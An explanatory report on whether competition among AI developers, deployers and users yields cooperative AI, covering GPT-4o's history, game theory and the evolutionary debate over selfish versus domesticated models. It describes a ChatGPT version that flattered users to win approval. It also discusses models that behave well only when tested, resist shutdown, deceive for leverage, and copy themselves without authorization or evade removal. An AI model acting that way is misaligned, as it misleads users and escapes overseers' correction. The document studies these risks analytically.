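# Whether competition among many AI developers and users produces cooperative AI

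## The question, the actors and the terms

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product that a company builds around a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge amount of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Which assistants exist next year depends on thousands of separate decisions. For example, a company releases one version of its model and discards the rest, a software firm switches its product to a cheaper model, or a user cancels a subscription because the answers have become annoying. Nobody directs these decisions as a whole, but together they cause some kinds of assistant to spread and others to disappear.

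Competition might favour assistants that serve people well, since people can leave the ones that don't. It might equally favour assistants that please people while misleading them, or that help their users while harming everyone else, or it might end with one or two companies deciding for everyone. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) describes firms, governments and users as one strategic ecosystem whose incentives can generate races, concentrated power or cooperation over safety.

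Three roles matter in this report. A developer (called a "provider" in papers on competition) trains a model and offers it to others. A deployer chooses a developer's model and builds a product on it. A user consults an AI assistant and acts on its answers. One company can hold two of these roles, as OpenAI does by developing the GPT models and running ChatGPT.

Some developers publish their models' trained parameters. Anyone can run, copy and modify these open-weight models, which multiplies the number of people making decisions. Hugging Face (2026), the main public site for sharing models, counted 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025. *Open Models Are Becoming Infrastructure, Not Just Alternatives* (theCUBE Research, 2026) gives a count of 2.96 million model repositories by August 2026. The number of derivatives of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese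 company Alibaba, grew by roughly 180 to 210 a day in the first seven months of 2026, according to a Hugging Face report that Constellation Research quotes.

### The life of one model

GPT-4o, which OpenAI put into ChatGPT in May 2024, has left an unusually full public record, and its life is nearly over.

Its character came from training, where OpenAI's staff make the decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company takes a base model, fine-tunes it on examples of ideal responses, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last step, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. The signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. For an update in April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down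 clicks. The company later concluded that this and other changes had together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts warrant. Users therefore influenced training too, though probably few of them realized that their clicks did this.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI chose its April update to ChatGPT. Engineers made many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful by their scores on intelligence and safety tests. The company then ran an A/B test, in which some users get one version and some another. Users preferred the responses of a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back daily,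 which had become an important measure for the product team. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and to flatter. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It chose HH based on the A/B test results and released it to everyone on Friday, 25 April.

By Sunday, complaints had persuaded OpenAI to withdraw the new version. That correction took only two days, which supports the view that users discipline developers. But the earlier version it restored was also sycophantic, according to its chief executive, and had gains in mathematics, science and coding that the company did not want to lose. OpenAI did not make a less flattering model, GPT-5, the default until August. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. This count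 does not show how many of the crises the chatbot caused, but it suggests that public complaints led OpenAI to remove the most glaring sycophancy while a milder form remained.

Deployers, meanwhile, made their own decisions on other grounds. GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, sells a programming assistant called Copilot. In May 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as Copilot's default model with OpenAI's newer GPT-4.1, citing better coding and instruction following (GitHub, 2025). That August it removed GPT-4o from Copilot Chat but kept using it for code completion (GitHub, *Deprecation of GPT-4o in Copilot Chat*, 2025). It removed GPT-4.1 as well on 1 June 2026 (GitHub, *GPT-4.1 deprecated*, 2026).

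A deployer can in principle play developers off against each other like this all the time, but many don't. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that only 35.8% of applications on OpenRouter, a service that gives applications access to many models through one connection, used two or more models in the latest month of data. Users also don't always share the deployer's freedom to choose. Since June 2026, people on GitHub's Copilot Free and Student plans have had to take whichever model Copilot's automatic setting picks, according to Roboin Blog's *GitHub removes manual model selection from Copilot Free and Student plans* (2026).

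OpenAI controlled the withdrawal of GPT-4o. It removed the model from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, restored it after some paying users objected, and retired it again on 13 February 2026. By then only 0.1% of users chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. OpenAI (2026) writes that these users' feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with changes to personality and new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Traits that users liked in a withdrawn model can thus continue in later ones, which matters for any argument about selection.

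The last stage is the programming interface through which deployers reach the model. OpenAI lists 14 January 2027 as the date GPT-4o will shut down there, and versions that customers have fine-tuned will stop working the same day. The company gave three months' notice, on 14 October 2026, although the page that lists the shutdown sets a minimum of six months for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline. Deployers can move to another developer or protest, and a thread on the OpenAI Developer Community forum contains a complaint about a shutdown "without required notice".

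### A game between two developers

In October 2025, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the head of ChatGPT told all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A developer's options depend on what its rivals do, and game theory is the usual tool for analyzing such choices.

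Suppose two developers, A and B, sell to the same customers, who together spend 12 units of money a year. Each developer either does a piece of safety work, which costs 1, or skips it. If both make the same choice, they split the market and take 6 each. If only one skips, it ships sooner and takes 9, leaving 3 for the other. Each developer that skips also causes scandals that cost each of them 1 in lost trust. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

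| | B does the work | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A does the work | 5, 5 | 1, 8 |
| A skips it | 8, 1 | 4, 4 |

If B does the work, A gets 5 by doing it too and 8 by skipping it. If B skips, A gets 1 by doing the work and 4 by skipping. A therefore skips the work no matter what B does. B is in the same position, so both skip and get 4 each, although each would get 5 if both did the work. Both skipping is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no actor gains by changing only its own choice.

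This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. When two of their acquaintances played it a hundred times, the players often cooperated, because a player who expects to meet the same opponent again has something to lose by cheating. Developers meet again at every release, so the single-round game probably overstates how hard it is for them to cooperate. But a player can respond only to cheating it can see, and rivals can't see most of each other's safety work.

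Suppose customers can compare the two developers, and when only one has skipped the work, some of its customers find out and cancel. Only one payoff changes: the lone skipper now gets 4 instead of 8. If B does the work, A gets 5 by doing it too and 4 by skipping it, so "work, work" has become an equilibrium.

"Skip, skip" is also still stable. When neither developer does the work, the comparison shows no difference and nobody cancels, and a developer that began to do the work alone would fall from 4 to 1. Neither developer would move away from either outcome on its own, yet one outcome is worse for both of them, so the fact that an outcome will last doesn't mean that it is desirable.

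The example assumes that customers who cancel give up on assistants altogether. If they moved to the careful rival instead, its payoff would rise from 1 to 5. Each developer would then get 5 for doing the work and 4 for skipping it, whatever the other did, and the bad equilibrium would disappear.

### What would count as success

The game's payoffs include only developers' gains, so an outcome that suits them may still be bad for everyone else. In this report, a cooperative equilibrium is one in which assistants serve their users well without shifting comparable harm onto others. "Cooperative" describes how the assistants treat people, so two developers cooperating to fix prices in secret would not qualify.

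A market can fail to produce cooperative AI in several ways, which call for different remedies. Assistants may fail their own users, as HH did when it told people their ideas were brilliant. Such a system is misaligned, meaning it pursues different aims from the people it is meant to serve. HH had learned to win approval rather than give the good answers its users needed.

An assistant may also do exactly what its user wants and hurt somebody else. For example, a restaurant owner might have an assistant write two hundred false reviews of a competitor across the street. The owner is pleased and renews the subscription. The harm to the competitor is an externality, an effect of a transaction on people who took no part in it. Better-informed users would help against flattery but not against this kind of harm, and fiercer competition among developers for the owner's business might well make it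 worse.

Alternatively, one or a few firms may come to control the market. Their assistants could be excellent, at least for a time. But good service would depend on those firms continuing to want to provide it, because users and deployers would have nowhere else to go. By contrast, the deployers who object to January's shutdown of GPT-4o can at least switch developers.

### Selection without a designer

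Nash equilibrium describes actors who choose. Much of what happens to AI models looks more like sorting: developers, deployers and hobbyists keep some models, copy or build on them, and drop others. Any regular difference in how often models with a given trait are kept, copied or built upon is a selection pressure. The replicator equation gives the arithmetic. In its discrete form, which moves from one period to the next,

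new share = old share × fitness ÷ average fitness,

where fitness measures how fast a type multiplies. A type gains ground when it does better than the average and loses ground when it does worse. Doing well in absolute terms is not enough.

The altered game, the one in which customers cancel and give up, can supply the fitness values. Picture many developers, each competing with a rival drawn at random, and let payoffs measure how fast each grows. If half of them do the safety work, a careful developer averages 3 (half the time it gets 5, half the time 1), a careless one gets 4 every time, and the average over all of them is 3.5. One period later the careful share is

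0.5 × 3 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 0.43.

The careful developers' share keeps falling from there. If they had started at 80%, they would have averaged 4.2 against 4, and their share would have grown. The population ends up at one of the game's two equilibria, depending on whether the careful developers' starting share is above or below the tipping point of three quarters. Nobody has to plan this outcome.

The equation assumes that types copy themselves faithfully and that no new type appears, whereas developers redesign their models deliberately and plan ahead. It also doesn't specify which traits have high fitness in practice, and researchers disagree about whether selection among AI models produces selfish systems or docile ones.

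### What the answer depends on

Whether competition leads to a cooperative equilibrium turns on a few conditions, and real markets meet them unevenly.

A market can reward quality only if users can judge it and pay for it. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated markets of arithmetic-solving agents in which accuracy rose from 37% to 94% when wrong answers cost money and fell to 10% when only the length of the answer cost money. Judging quality also takes effort. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that recover from failures partly with human help. Serving humans benefits those systems only if people direct the help accurately enough towards the systems that served them, which requires checking. In the model, selection also acts on whether people check. If everyone shares the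 benefit of checking equally, people who leave it to others do better than people who check, and checking dies out.

Providers have to differ for competition to help users. Switching gains a user nothing if every developer's assistant has the same bias, but a theorem on competition shows that one user can do well among biased providers when their biases offset one another.

The harms have to fall on the people who choose the model. The restaurant owner's neighbour is a clear case where they don't, because the neighbour is harmed by a model someone else chose. The Copilot student is a milder case, because the student has to deal with the mistakes of a model the deployer picked.

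Entry to the market also has to stay open, so that a developer that serves people badly can lose them to a newcomer. The recent record is fairly encouraging. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports that a standard index of concentration in the market for running language models fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, roughly equivalent to going from two equal firms to five. The index covers only firms already selling, so it doesn't measure how much a new one would have to spend to train a competitive model.

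## Whether selection among AI models breeds selfish or docile systems

The replicator equation requires a fitness value for each type, and in the AI market those values come from whoever keeps, copies and discards the models. Since 2023 a small group of philosophers, biologists and AI researchers, who agree on most of the biology, has been debating whether people are acting like dog breeders, who get roughly the animals they want, or whether AI models are becoming a wild population, in which the traits that spread are the ones that help their carriers spread.

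### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ (variation), new individuals resemble the ones they derive from (inheritance), and some variants leave more successors than others (differential reproduction). None of these requires genes, so they can also apply to languages, car designs or software. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, a 2023 paper by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, applies them to AI, which clearly fits.

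Variation is plentiful, since developers release versions that differ in size, training and character, and hobbyists fine-tune open-weight models for their own purposes. Inheritance is clearest when someone copies a model's weights (its trained parameters) and adjusts them. But traits can also pass on when a deployer reuses its standing instructions with a new model, or when a developer trains a model from scratch on the data and methods that worked last time. Hendrycks counts all of this as inheritance, because the condition requires only resemblance. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* goes further and simulates populations that evolve although their members never reproduce. Models also reproduce at different rates. GitHub dropped GPT-4o from Copilot Chat while people were publishing about 200 new derivatives of Qwen a day.

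Meeting the conditions doesn't settle which traits spread. Hendrycks relies on the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average into two parts:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is a model's score on the trait, w is the number of successors it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between a successor's score and its source's. The first term measures selection and is positive when models with higher scores leave more successors. The second measures any change in the trait as it is passed on.

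A population of models can become less deceptive even when the more deceptive models leave more successors. Suppose two equally common models score 0.2 and 0.6 on a test of deceptiveness, for an average of 0.4, and people build three successors on the more deceptive model for every one they build on the other. If the successors are exact copies, the average rises to 0.5. If developers instead retrain every successor to score 0.15 lower than its source, the average falls to 0.35.

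Dog breeders traditionally had little influence over that second term, since they could choose the parents but not change what the puppies inherited. AI developers influence it all the time. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls the inheritance of learned improvements "Lamarckian", after the pre-Darwinian theory that parents pass on what they acquire during life. Hendrycks's appendix gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, which requires that successors retain the variation without a bias in how they develop. Retraining every generation in the same direction is such a bias. However, retraining works only on faults that developers can detect, and much of the dispute is about what they can detect.

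### From competition to selfish traits

Hendrycks argues that companies and armies that let AI systems do more of the work with less checking will beat those that don't, so people will gradually hand over more decisions. He also expects them to give their systems different constraints. One company might tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has every option the first has and some extra ones, so it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it.

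Some traits help an AI system spread whether or not they help anyone else. Hendrycks lists being useful, but also merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining resources and influence. A firm is more likely to keep a system that has become part of its daily operations than one that is easy to deactivate. Something slightly similar happened in 2025, when OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after paying users objected to losing it, though the company retired the model for good six months later.

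His other main premise is that evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Altruism also evolves in nature, but he expects the mechanisms that produce it to exclude people. Reciprocity lasts only while each side has something to offer, and people may have little to offer a far more capable system. Kin selection favours helping relatives, and AI systems would be much closer kin to each other than to people. Group selection makes members of a group kind to each other and often vicious to outsiders. He concludes that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish.

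Hendrycks recognizes that the step about law-breaking depends on enforcement, because an agent that follows the law less strictly wins only if the fines don't exceed the profits. He also uses "selfish" broadly, to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. His examples include a system that puts people out of work without having any concept of a human. Even a combine harvester nearly fits this definition. Markets will plausibly produce selfish AI in this sense, but that doesn't imply they will produce systems that fight to stay switched on.

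Hendrycks thinks people couldn't simply breed the bad traits out, because tests mostly select for passing tests. Volkswagen built cars that ran cleanly during emissions tests and polluted on the road, and an AI system that can tell when it is being tested could likewise behave well only during tests. Punishment has the same weakness. Societies have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it, because aggressive people learn when to hold back. A developer that removes selfish traits may also end up with a less competitive product while someone else sells the selfish version. By the time a fault shows, businesses may depend on the system too much to withdraw it.

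Hendrycks also questions how freely the breeders choose. A company under pressure from rivals picks the traits that keep it competitive, which may not be the ones it would like. He therefore sees little point in separating artificial from natural selection. The game between two developers in the previous section partly supports this view, since both developers chose freely and ended up with an outcome that neither preferred.

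### The reply from domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI undergoes selection in the minimal sense, which includes deliberate breeding, and then predicts the results of blind selection, in which nobody chooses.

To distinguish the two, they borrow Godfrey-Smith's idea of a Darwinian space, which places a population along several dimensions instead of asking only whether it evolves by natural selection. These dimensions include how faithfully its members copy, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Bacteria adapting to an antibiotic are near the fully Darwinian corner of this space. AI models are some distance from it because developers borrow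 ideas from each other, which mixes lines of descent, and new designs often arrive in large jumps. Most importantly, people with some foresight influence both which variants appear and which ones survive.

One test for domestication is who controls reproduction. By that standard, dogs are domesticated and house cats only partly so, because most cats choose their own mates. AI models are fully domesticated for now. OpenAI decided to build GPT-5; GPT-4 did not produce it by making slightly altered copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Because people control the copying, the result depends on what they want. Breeders who wanted meek and obedient dogs got them by killing the ones that bit people or preventing them from breeding.

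Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, and Boudry and Friederich don't claim otherwise. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army that selects AI systems for lethality is domesticating them too. But they deny that selection will produce an urge to dominate that nobody asked for, and they argue that competition need not produce one either. They point to airlines, which became much safer while competing hard because passengers cared about safety, regulators enforced it and careless carriers bore the consequences of accidents. They concede that AI is a harder case because it can fail in many more ways and its developers understand it less well than engineers understand aircraft.

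I doubt that Hendrycks's conclusion holds in its original form, because the minimal conditions do not imply selfishness. His point about constrained choice still holds, though. Airline passengers can refuse to fly with a careless carrier, and they are the ones who die in a crash. But where the buyer can't recognize the danger or doesn't bear the harm, control over copying may change little.

### Who chooses, and what they choose among

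If people do the selecting among AI models, customers and regulators may well influence the values of future systems more than developers' own ideals do. Companies that ignore what customers want tend to lose them, and the law restricts what any company can sell. Both pressures were already shaping GPT-4. Many predictions instead assume that the team that first builds a human-level system will do the selecting, and that its intentions will shape everything after it. But AI has improved in small steps, and there may never be a clear first. The main reason for doubt is that development could become concentrated. If training costs leave only a few firms in the market, or a government takes over development, the intentions of those in charge will matter much more.

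In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler (2026) sees no reason to expect AI systems to have a survival drive by default, because their own survival isn't part of the training objective. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, and one that fails to stay alive passes nothing on. Machine learning selects parameters, network designs, training procedures and datasets based on task performance. Training adjusts the parameters little by little to reduce errors, and even a poor intermediate version supplies information for the next adjustment. A model can still imitate a survival drive because it learned from text by people who want to live.

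In *Darwin's LLMs*, the Substack writer bturtel objects that the replicator in AI could be any pattern of weights that makes a model more likely to be copied, rather than the whole model. Similarly, genes replicate, and animals carry them. Dependence on human developers doesn't rule out selection either, since parasites also rely on bodies that other genes built.

The two arguments apply to different stages. Drexler seems right about selection within a training run. Between releases, people do keep or drop whole products, and OpenAI carried traits that users liked in GPT-4o into later models. But this selection passes on whatever pleases people, including flattery. Drexler sees that as the danger, with social media feeds as the precedent. The feeds did what their operators selected them to do and still caused harm.

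### Many breeders or an ecology

The virologist Viktor Müller, the AI researcher Luc Steels and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. Their distinction is close to Boudry and Friederich's between domesticated and feral AI, but the two groups disagree about how near the ecosystem scenario is.

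Their example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a digital world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Nobody tells the programs what to do, and parasites evolve among them. Their example of a system edging toward one is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests whether the new version is better. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry points out that people chose those tests, two sets of programming problems, and that an agent's score largely determines whether it produces offspring. That makes the process closer to breeding than to an ecosystem, however clever the new versions are.

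Open-weight models are a harder case for the domestication argument. In passages that Boudry quotes, Müller and his coauthors object that the argument presumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread. To them this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". Boudry replies that selection by many people is still breeding. Thousands of people produced medieval crop varieties and dog breeds with no central programme and often without much thought. He adds that people's varied tastes should make AI models less likely to all converge on one selfish type, just as dogs were bred in many directions.

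The dog example supports Boudry only in part. Greyhound breeders wanted speed and terrier breeders wanted dogs that would follow a rat down a hole, so the breeds diverged. But nearly all breeders wanted dogs that didn't bite their owners, and nearly all breeds turned out that way. Variety among selectors therefore protects against convergence only on traits they disagree about. Most people who choose AI models want them cheap, capable and able to finish a job without much supervision. Most also want obedience, which supports his argument, but the shared demand for capability and independence could bring other traits with it.

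Open weights also make it harder to undo a mistake. A breeder can put down a dangerous dog, and OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update within days because it ran every copy, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, a Hungarian institute that publicized the April paper, the paper calls for keeping the reproduction of AI systems under "absolute and complete" centralized human control. The open-weight market failed that standard long ago if reproduction includes a person downloading and altering a model. It still largely meets the standard if reproduction means only copying that no person started, and Boudry's case is strongest under that narrower definition.

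Müller and colleagues add that selection acts at several points in a model's life. A developer may select for docility, and then a platform may favour whatever holds attention or gets past filters, while attackers look for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry accepts this but says that people with bad aims are still breeding such systems, much as tobacco companies designed cigarettes to be addictive. He is right that this isn't blind evolution, but those who select later can still undo a developer's good breeding, and the harm is no smaller because somebody intended it. The distinction mainly affects the remedy, since the law can punish people who breed harmful systems, whereas systems that copy themselves have to be contained.

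### What breeders can see

Boudry condensed his case into a commentary for the same journal. In their *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that even controlled breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge increasingly complex systems by their outward behaviour, or phenotype, and such testing can miss rare catastrophic failures.

Testing can miss rare failures. If a model passes all of 10,000 independent tests, the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a model used a million times a day would fail about 300 times a day. This calculation assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use and that the model behaves the same way in both.

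Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that people can select for behaviour without understanding the mechanism behind it, as dog breeders did for millennia without knowing anything about genes. That's true, but *The Selfish Machine?* notes that some potato varieties bred this way unexpectedly turned poisonous. Ignorance of the mechanism would be more dangerous with AI if, unlike a potato, a system could detect that it was being tested, a possibility Hendrycks raised in 2023.

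The April paper also argued that animals are a poor guide because people selected them for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which hardly affect whether people can control them. People select AI for cognitive capacity, and superior cognitive capacity is what lets humans control animals. Boudry's counterexample is the chess computer, which has far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming any harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves. His own paper with Friederich describes such programs as narrow and unaware of their situation, and predicts that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that do understand their situation, because these will be more powerful. Chess computers show that skill alone doesn't create a wish to escape, but they provide little evidence about systems that can write code, use the internet and understand how people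 evaluate them.

The two sides also differ over deception. Müller and colleagues see deceptive behaviour in current models as a source of leverage over people, which could help a system gain further abilities, including replication. Boudry thinks language models only appear to deceive, by continuing the kinds of stories they learned from. He argues that deceit in biology benefits the deceiver's genes, whereas a deployed model's future propagation doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He adds that AI companies retrain models that deceive, so deception lowers fitness.

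That last claim holds for deception that companies notice, but the claim about propagation is too strong. OpenAI released its flattering version of ChatGPT because users preferred it in a trial, so the impression it made on people did determine whether it spread, and this required no intent on the model's part. Boudry more convincingly argues that deceptiveness would build up gradually only if deceptive models did better and went uncorrected for many generations. Neither the April paper nor the July reply demonstrates such a lineage.

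The two sides are closer on policy than their exchange suggests. The reply invokes the precautionary principle and calls for regulation now, before the danger is obvious. Boudry distrusts that principle. He blames it for delaying nuclear power and genetically modified rice, and for the many deaths and illnesses that resulted. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Telling the breeder case from the ecosystem case

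A week after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, complained that regulators can't act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone makes it measurable. They propose assessing five properties of an AI system together with the software around it:

- whether it can create new instances of itself;
- whether prompts, memories, code or other changes persist from one instance to the next;
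- whether something generates variation, such as fine-tuning or self-modification;
- whether rewards, markets or evasion of controls favour some variants over others;
- whether it can reach browsers, cloud computers or other outside resources.

Developers of high-impact agents would record which earlier versions their agents' prompts, memories and merged models came from. They would also have to run shutdown tests before release and follow limits, such as not letting agents acquire cloud computing on their own.

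The proposal is clearer about what to record than about what limits to set. Its limits are mostly prohibitions, and it gives no numbers for how much variation or persistence is too much. Ordinary AI agents that remember past work, use the internet and compete for customers already have several of the five properties. Replication without a human decision would make the most difference, and Boudry and Friederich's test also addresses it.

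The technical obstacles to this kind of evolution are falling. The July reply cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorized copies. The experiments in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (November 2026) added inheritance with variation. A language model reproduced inside a closed environment, and selection improved how well its descendants copied themselves. But the environment supplied the training and computing, most mutations were lethal, and a lineage that learned to copy itself perfectly stopped evolving. These replicators show that such evolution is possible, but they are still far from a population that could support itself outside a laboratory.

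Such a population would need each copy to leave, on average, more than one successor before somebody deletes it. Suppose a copy makes another every ten days and defenders delete each copy after four. It leaves 0.4 successors on average, and the lineage dies out. A variant that hides for twenty days leaves two, and spreads. Imperfect removal would then select for hiding, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria, a danger that Boudry and his critics both recognize. Boudry expects an arms race without a permanent winner, as with computer viruses. But *The Selfish Machine?* classes most computer viruses as marginal cases of evolution because they don't vary, so their history is weaker reassurance about programs that do. To start this process, a model that broke out of a test environment, as several did in 2026, would also have to copy itself, pass on its differences and outlast attempts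 to remove it.

The best way to distinguish the two cases would therefore be to see what happens when people stop wanting a model. In the breeder case, copying falls once developers, deployers and users change their criteria, and the traits that spread are ones that somebody chose, even if foolishly or maliciously. In the ecosystem case, models keep multiplying after everyone responsible has tried to stop them, and the variants that best evade removal multiply fastest. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT even though the model had admirers. An abandoned open-weight model may stay on thousands of disks, but it gains new copies only when somebody downloads it or sets a program to do so. By this measure, today's market still fits the breeder case, although a great many people do the selecting and they cannot recall open-weight models after release.

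## How competition can serve one user even when every provider is biased

Users can choose only among the AI models that developers offer, and no developer wants exactly what its users want. Collina, Goel and colleagues prove in *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025, revised 2026) that competition between providers can still serve a user nearly as well as a perfectly aligned assistant would, if the providers' biases offset one another. Their leading example is a doctor who consults medical AI models built or sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours better treatments, other things being equal, but it also favours its sponsor's drugs.

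### What one biased adviser gives away

The proof builds on Bayesian persuasion, a model of advice that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. An informed sender commits in advance to a rule for what to say in each situation. The receiver knows the rule, hears the message, works out how likely each situation now is, and does whatever is best for her. An AI provider makes roughly this kind of commitment when it releases a model with fixed parameters.

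A sender can profit a great deal without breaking its rule. Suppose a shopping assistant knows which of ten products are good, and each has an independent 30% chance of being good. The user wants to be right about as many products as possible, and the assistant wants her to buy as many as possible. Without advice she would buy nothing and be right about seven of the ten on average. The assistant's best rule is to recommend every good product and three in seven of the bad ones. A recommended product is then good exactly half the time, which is just enough to make buying it reasonable. On average she buys six products, three good and three bad. She is right about the three good ones and the four bad ones she didn't buy, so she still averages seven and gains nothing from the assistant's knowledge.

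Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, prove that this holds whenever the items are independent. If the items are correlated, the user may gain something, because a message about one also reveals information about the others. But even if the adviser uses whichever of its optimal rules is best for her, she closes at most half the gap between her unaided score and a perfect one. In the shopping example, that would bring her to at most 8.5 out of ten.

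The doctor's case is similar. Suppose, for illustration, that two drugs are equally likely to be right for a patient, and the doctor gets u = 1 for prescribing the right one and 0 for the wrong one. Provider 1 gets 0.4u, plus 0.6 if she prescribes drug 1. With honest advice, she is always right and prescribes drug 1 half the time, so the provider gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7 on average. If its model always recommends drug 1, the provider gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.8. A monopolist therefore always recommends its own drug, and the doctor gets 0.5 on average, the same as if she chose at random.

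### Adding a rival with the opposite bias

Provider 2 now enters, with the same preferences except that it favours drug 2. The doctor tries both models, works out which would give her better results on average, and uses only that one. Collina and colleagues call this the best-AI selection game. Each provider cares about which drug she prescribes whether or not she uses its model, and it earns nothing merely from being chosen.

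| Advice the doctor follows | Doctor | Provider 1 | Provider 2, favouring drug 2 | Provider 2, favouring drug 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drug 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Honest | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If both models always recommend their own provider's drug, the doctor is indifferent between them. If she picks provider 1, provider 2 gets only 0.2, because half the patients receive the wrong drug and none of them receives drug 2. If provider 2 offered an honest model instead, she would switch to it and provider 2 would get 0.7, so the bad outcome is not an equilibrium.

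Partly honest advice can't be an equilibrium either. Whichever drug she prescribes, exactly one provider collects the 0.6, so the two payoffs add up to 0.8u + 0.6. With honest advice, the total is 1.4, or 0.7 each. If the advice is worse, the total is lower, so at least one provider gets less than 0.7 and would gain by becoming honest. The unchosen model must also be honest in equilibrium. Otherwise, the chosen provider could start biasing its advice toward its own drug and still have the better model.

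### The general theorem

The drug example works because the providers' biases cancel when their payoffs are added together. Market alignment is the general form of that condition. Let u(a, y) be what the user gets from action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be what provider i gets. All of these values lie between 0 and 1. The market is aligned with error ε if there are weights w₁, …, wₖ, none of them negative, and a constant c such that, for every action and every state,

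u(a, y) − ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c ≤ u(a, y) + ε.

In the drug example, u = 1.25U₁ + 1.25U₂ − 0.75 exactly, so ε = 0. The paper makes the weights add up to 1 for convenience, but their total doesn't affect this theorem. The weights have to exist, but nobody in the market has to know them.

Let V* be what the user would get on average from a perfectly aligned provider, one that wants exactly what she wants. The theorem is that she gets at least V* − 2ε in every Nash equilibrium of the best-AI selection game.

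The proof starts by supposing that in some equilibrium the user gets V, which is less than V* − 2ε. Any provider could then switch to the conversation rule that a perfectly aligned provider would use. The user would choose that provider, because V was the best offer she had and V* is better. The result would be the same whichever provider switched, because she uses only one model and it would follow the same rule.

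In an equilibrium no provider gains by switching. So for every provider i,

average of Uᵢ under aligned advice ≤ average of Uᵢ in the equilibrium.

Multiply each of these inequalities by wᵢ and add them up. Because no weight is negative, none of the inequalities turns round, and

average of ΣwᵢUᵢ under aligned advice ≤ average of ΣwᵢUᵢ in the equilibrium.

Market alignment says how far each side can be from the user's own payoff. The left side is at least V* − c − ε, and the right side is at most V − c + ε. Therefore

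V* − c − ε ≤ V − c + ε.

The constant c cancels, so V ≥ V* − 2ε. This contradicts the supposition, so the user gets at least V* − 2ε.

If ε is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1 compared with perfect alignment. The proof requires the weighted sum to track her payoff, but no individual provider has to resemble her. The sum has to track her payoff only for outcomes that could arise in an equilibrium or under aligned advice, so providers' odd preferences about other outcomes do no harm. The benchmark V* is limited by the information available to a perfectly aligned provider. If every medical model lacks the same piece of information, competition between them won't supply it.

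### When the providers share a bias

Suppose instead that both providers favour drug 1, perhaps because the same company sponsors them. If both models always recommend it, each provider gets 0.8 (last column of the table). A provider that became honest would get only 0.7, so the bad outcome is stable, and the doctor is no better off than under a monopoly. No choice of weights helps, because adding two copies of the same bias doesn't cancel it. The smallest possible ε is 0.5, so the theorem guarantees her only 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

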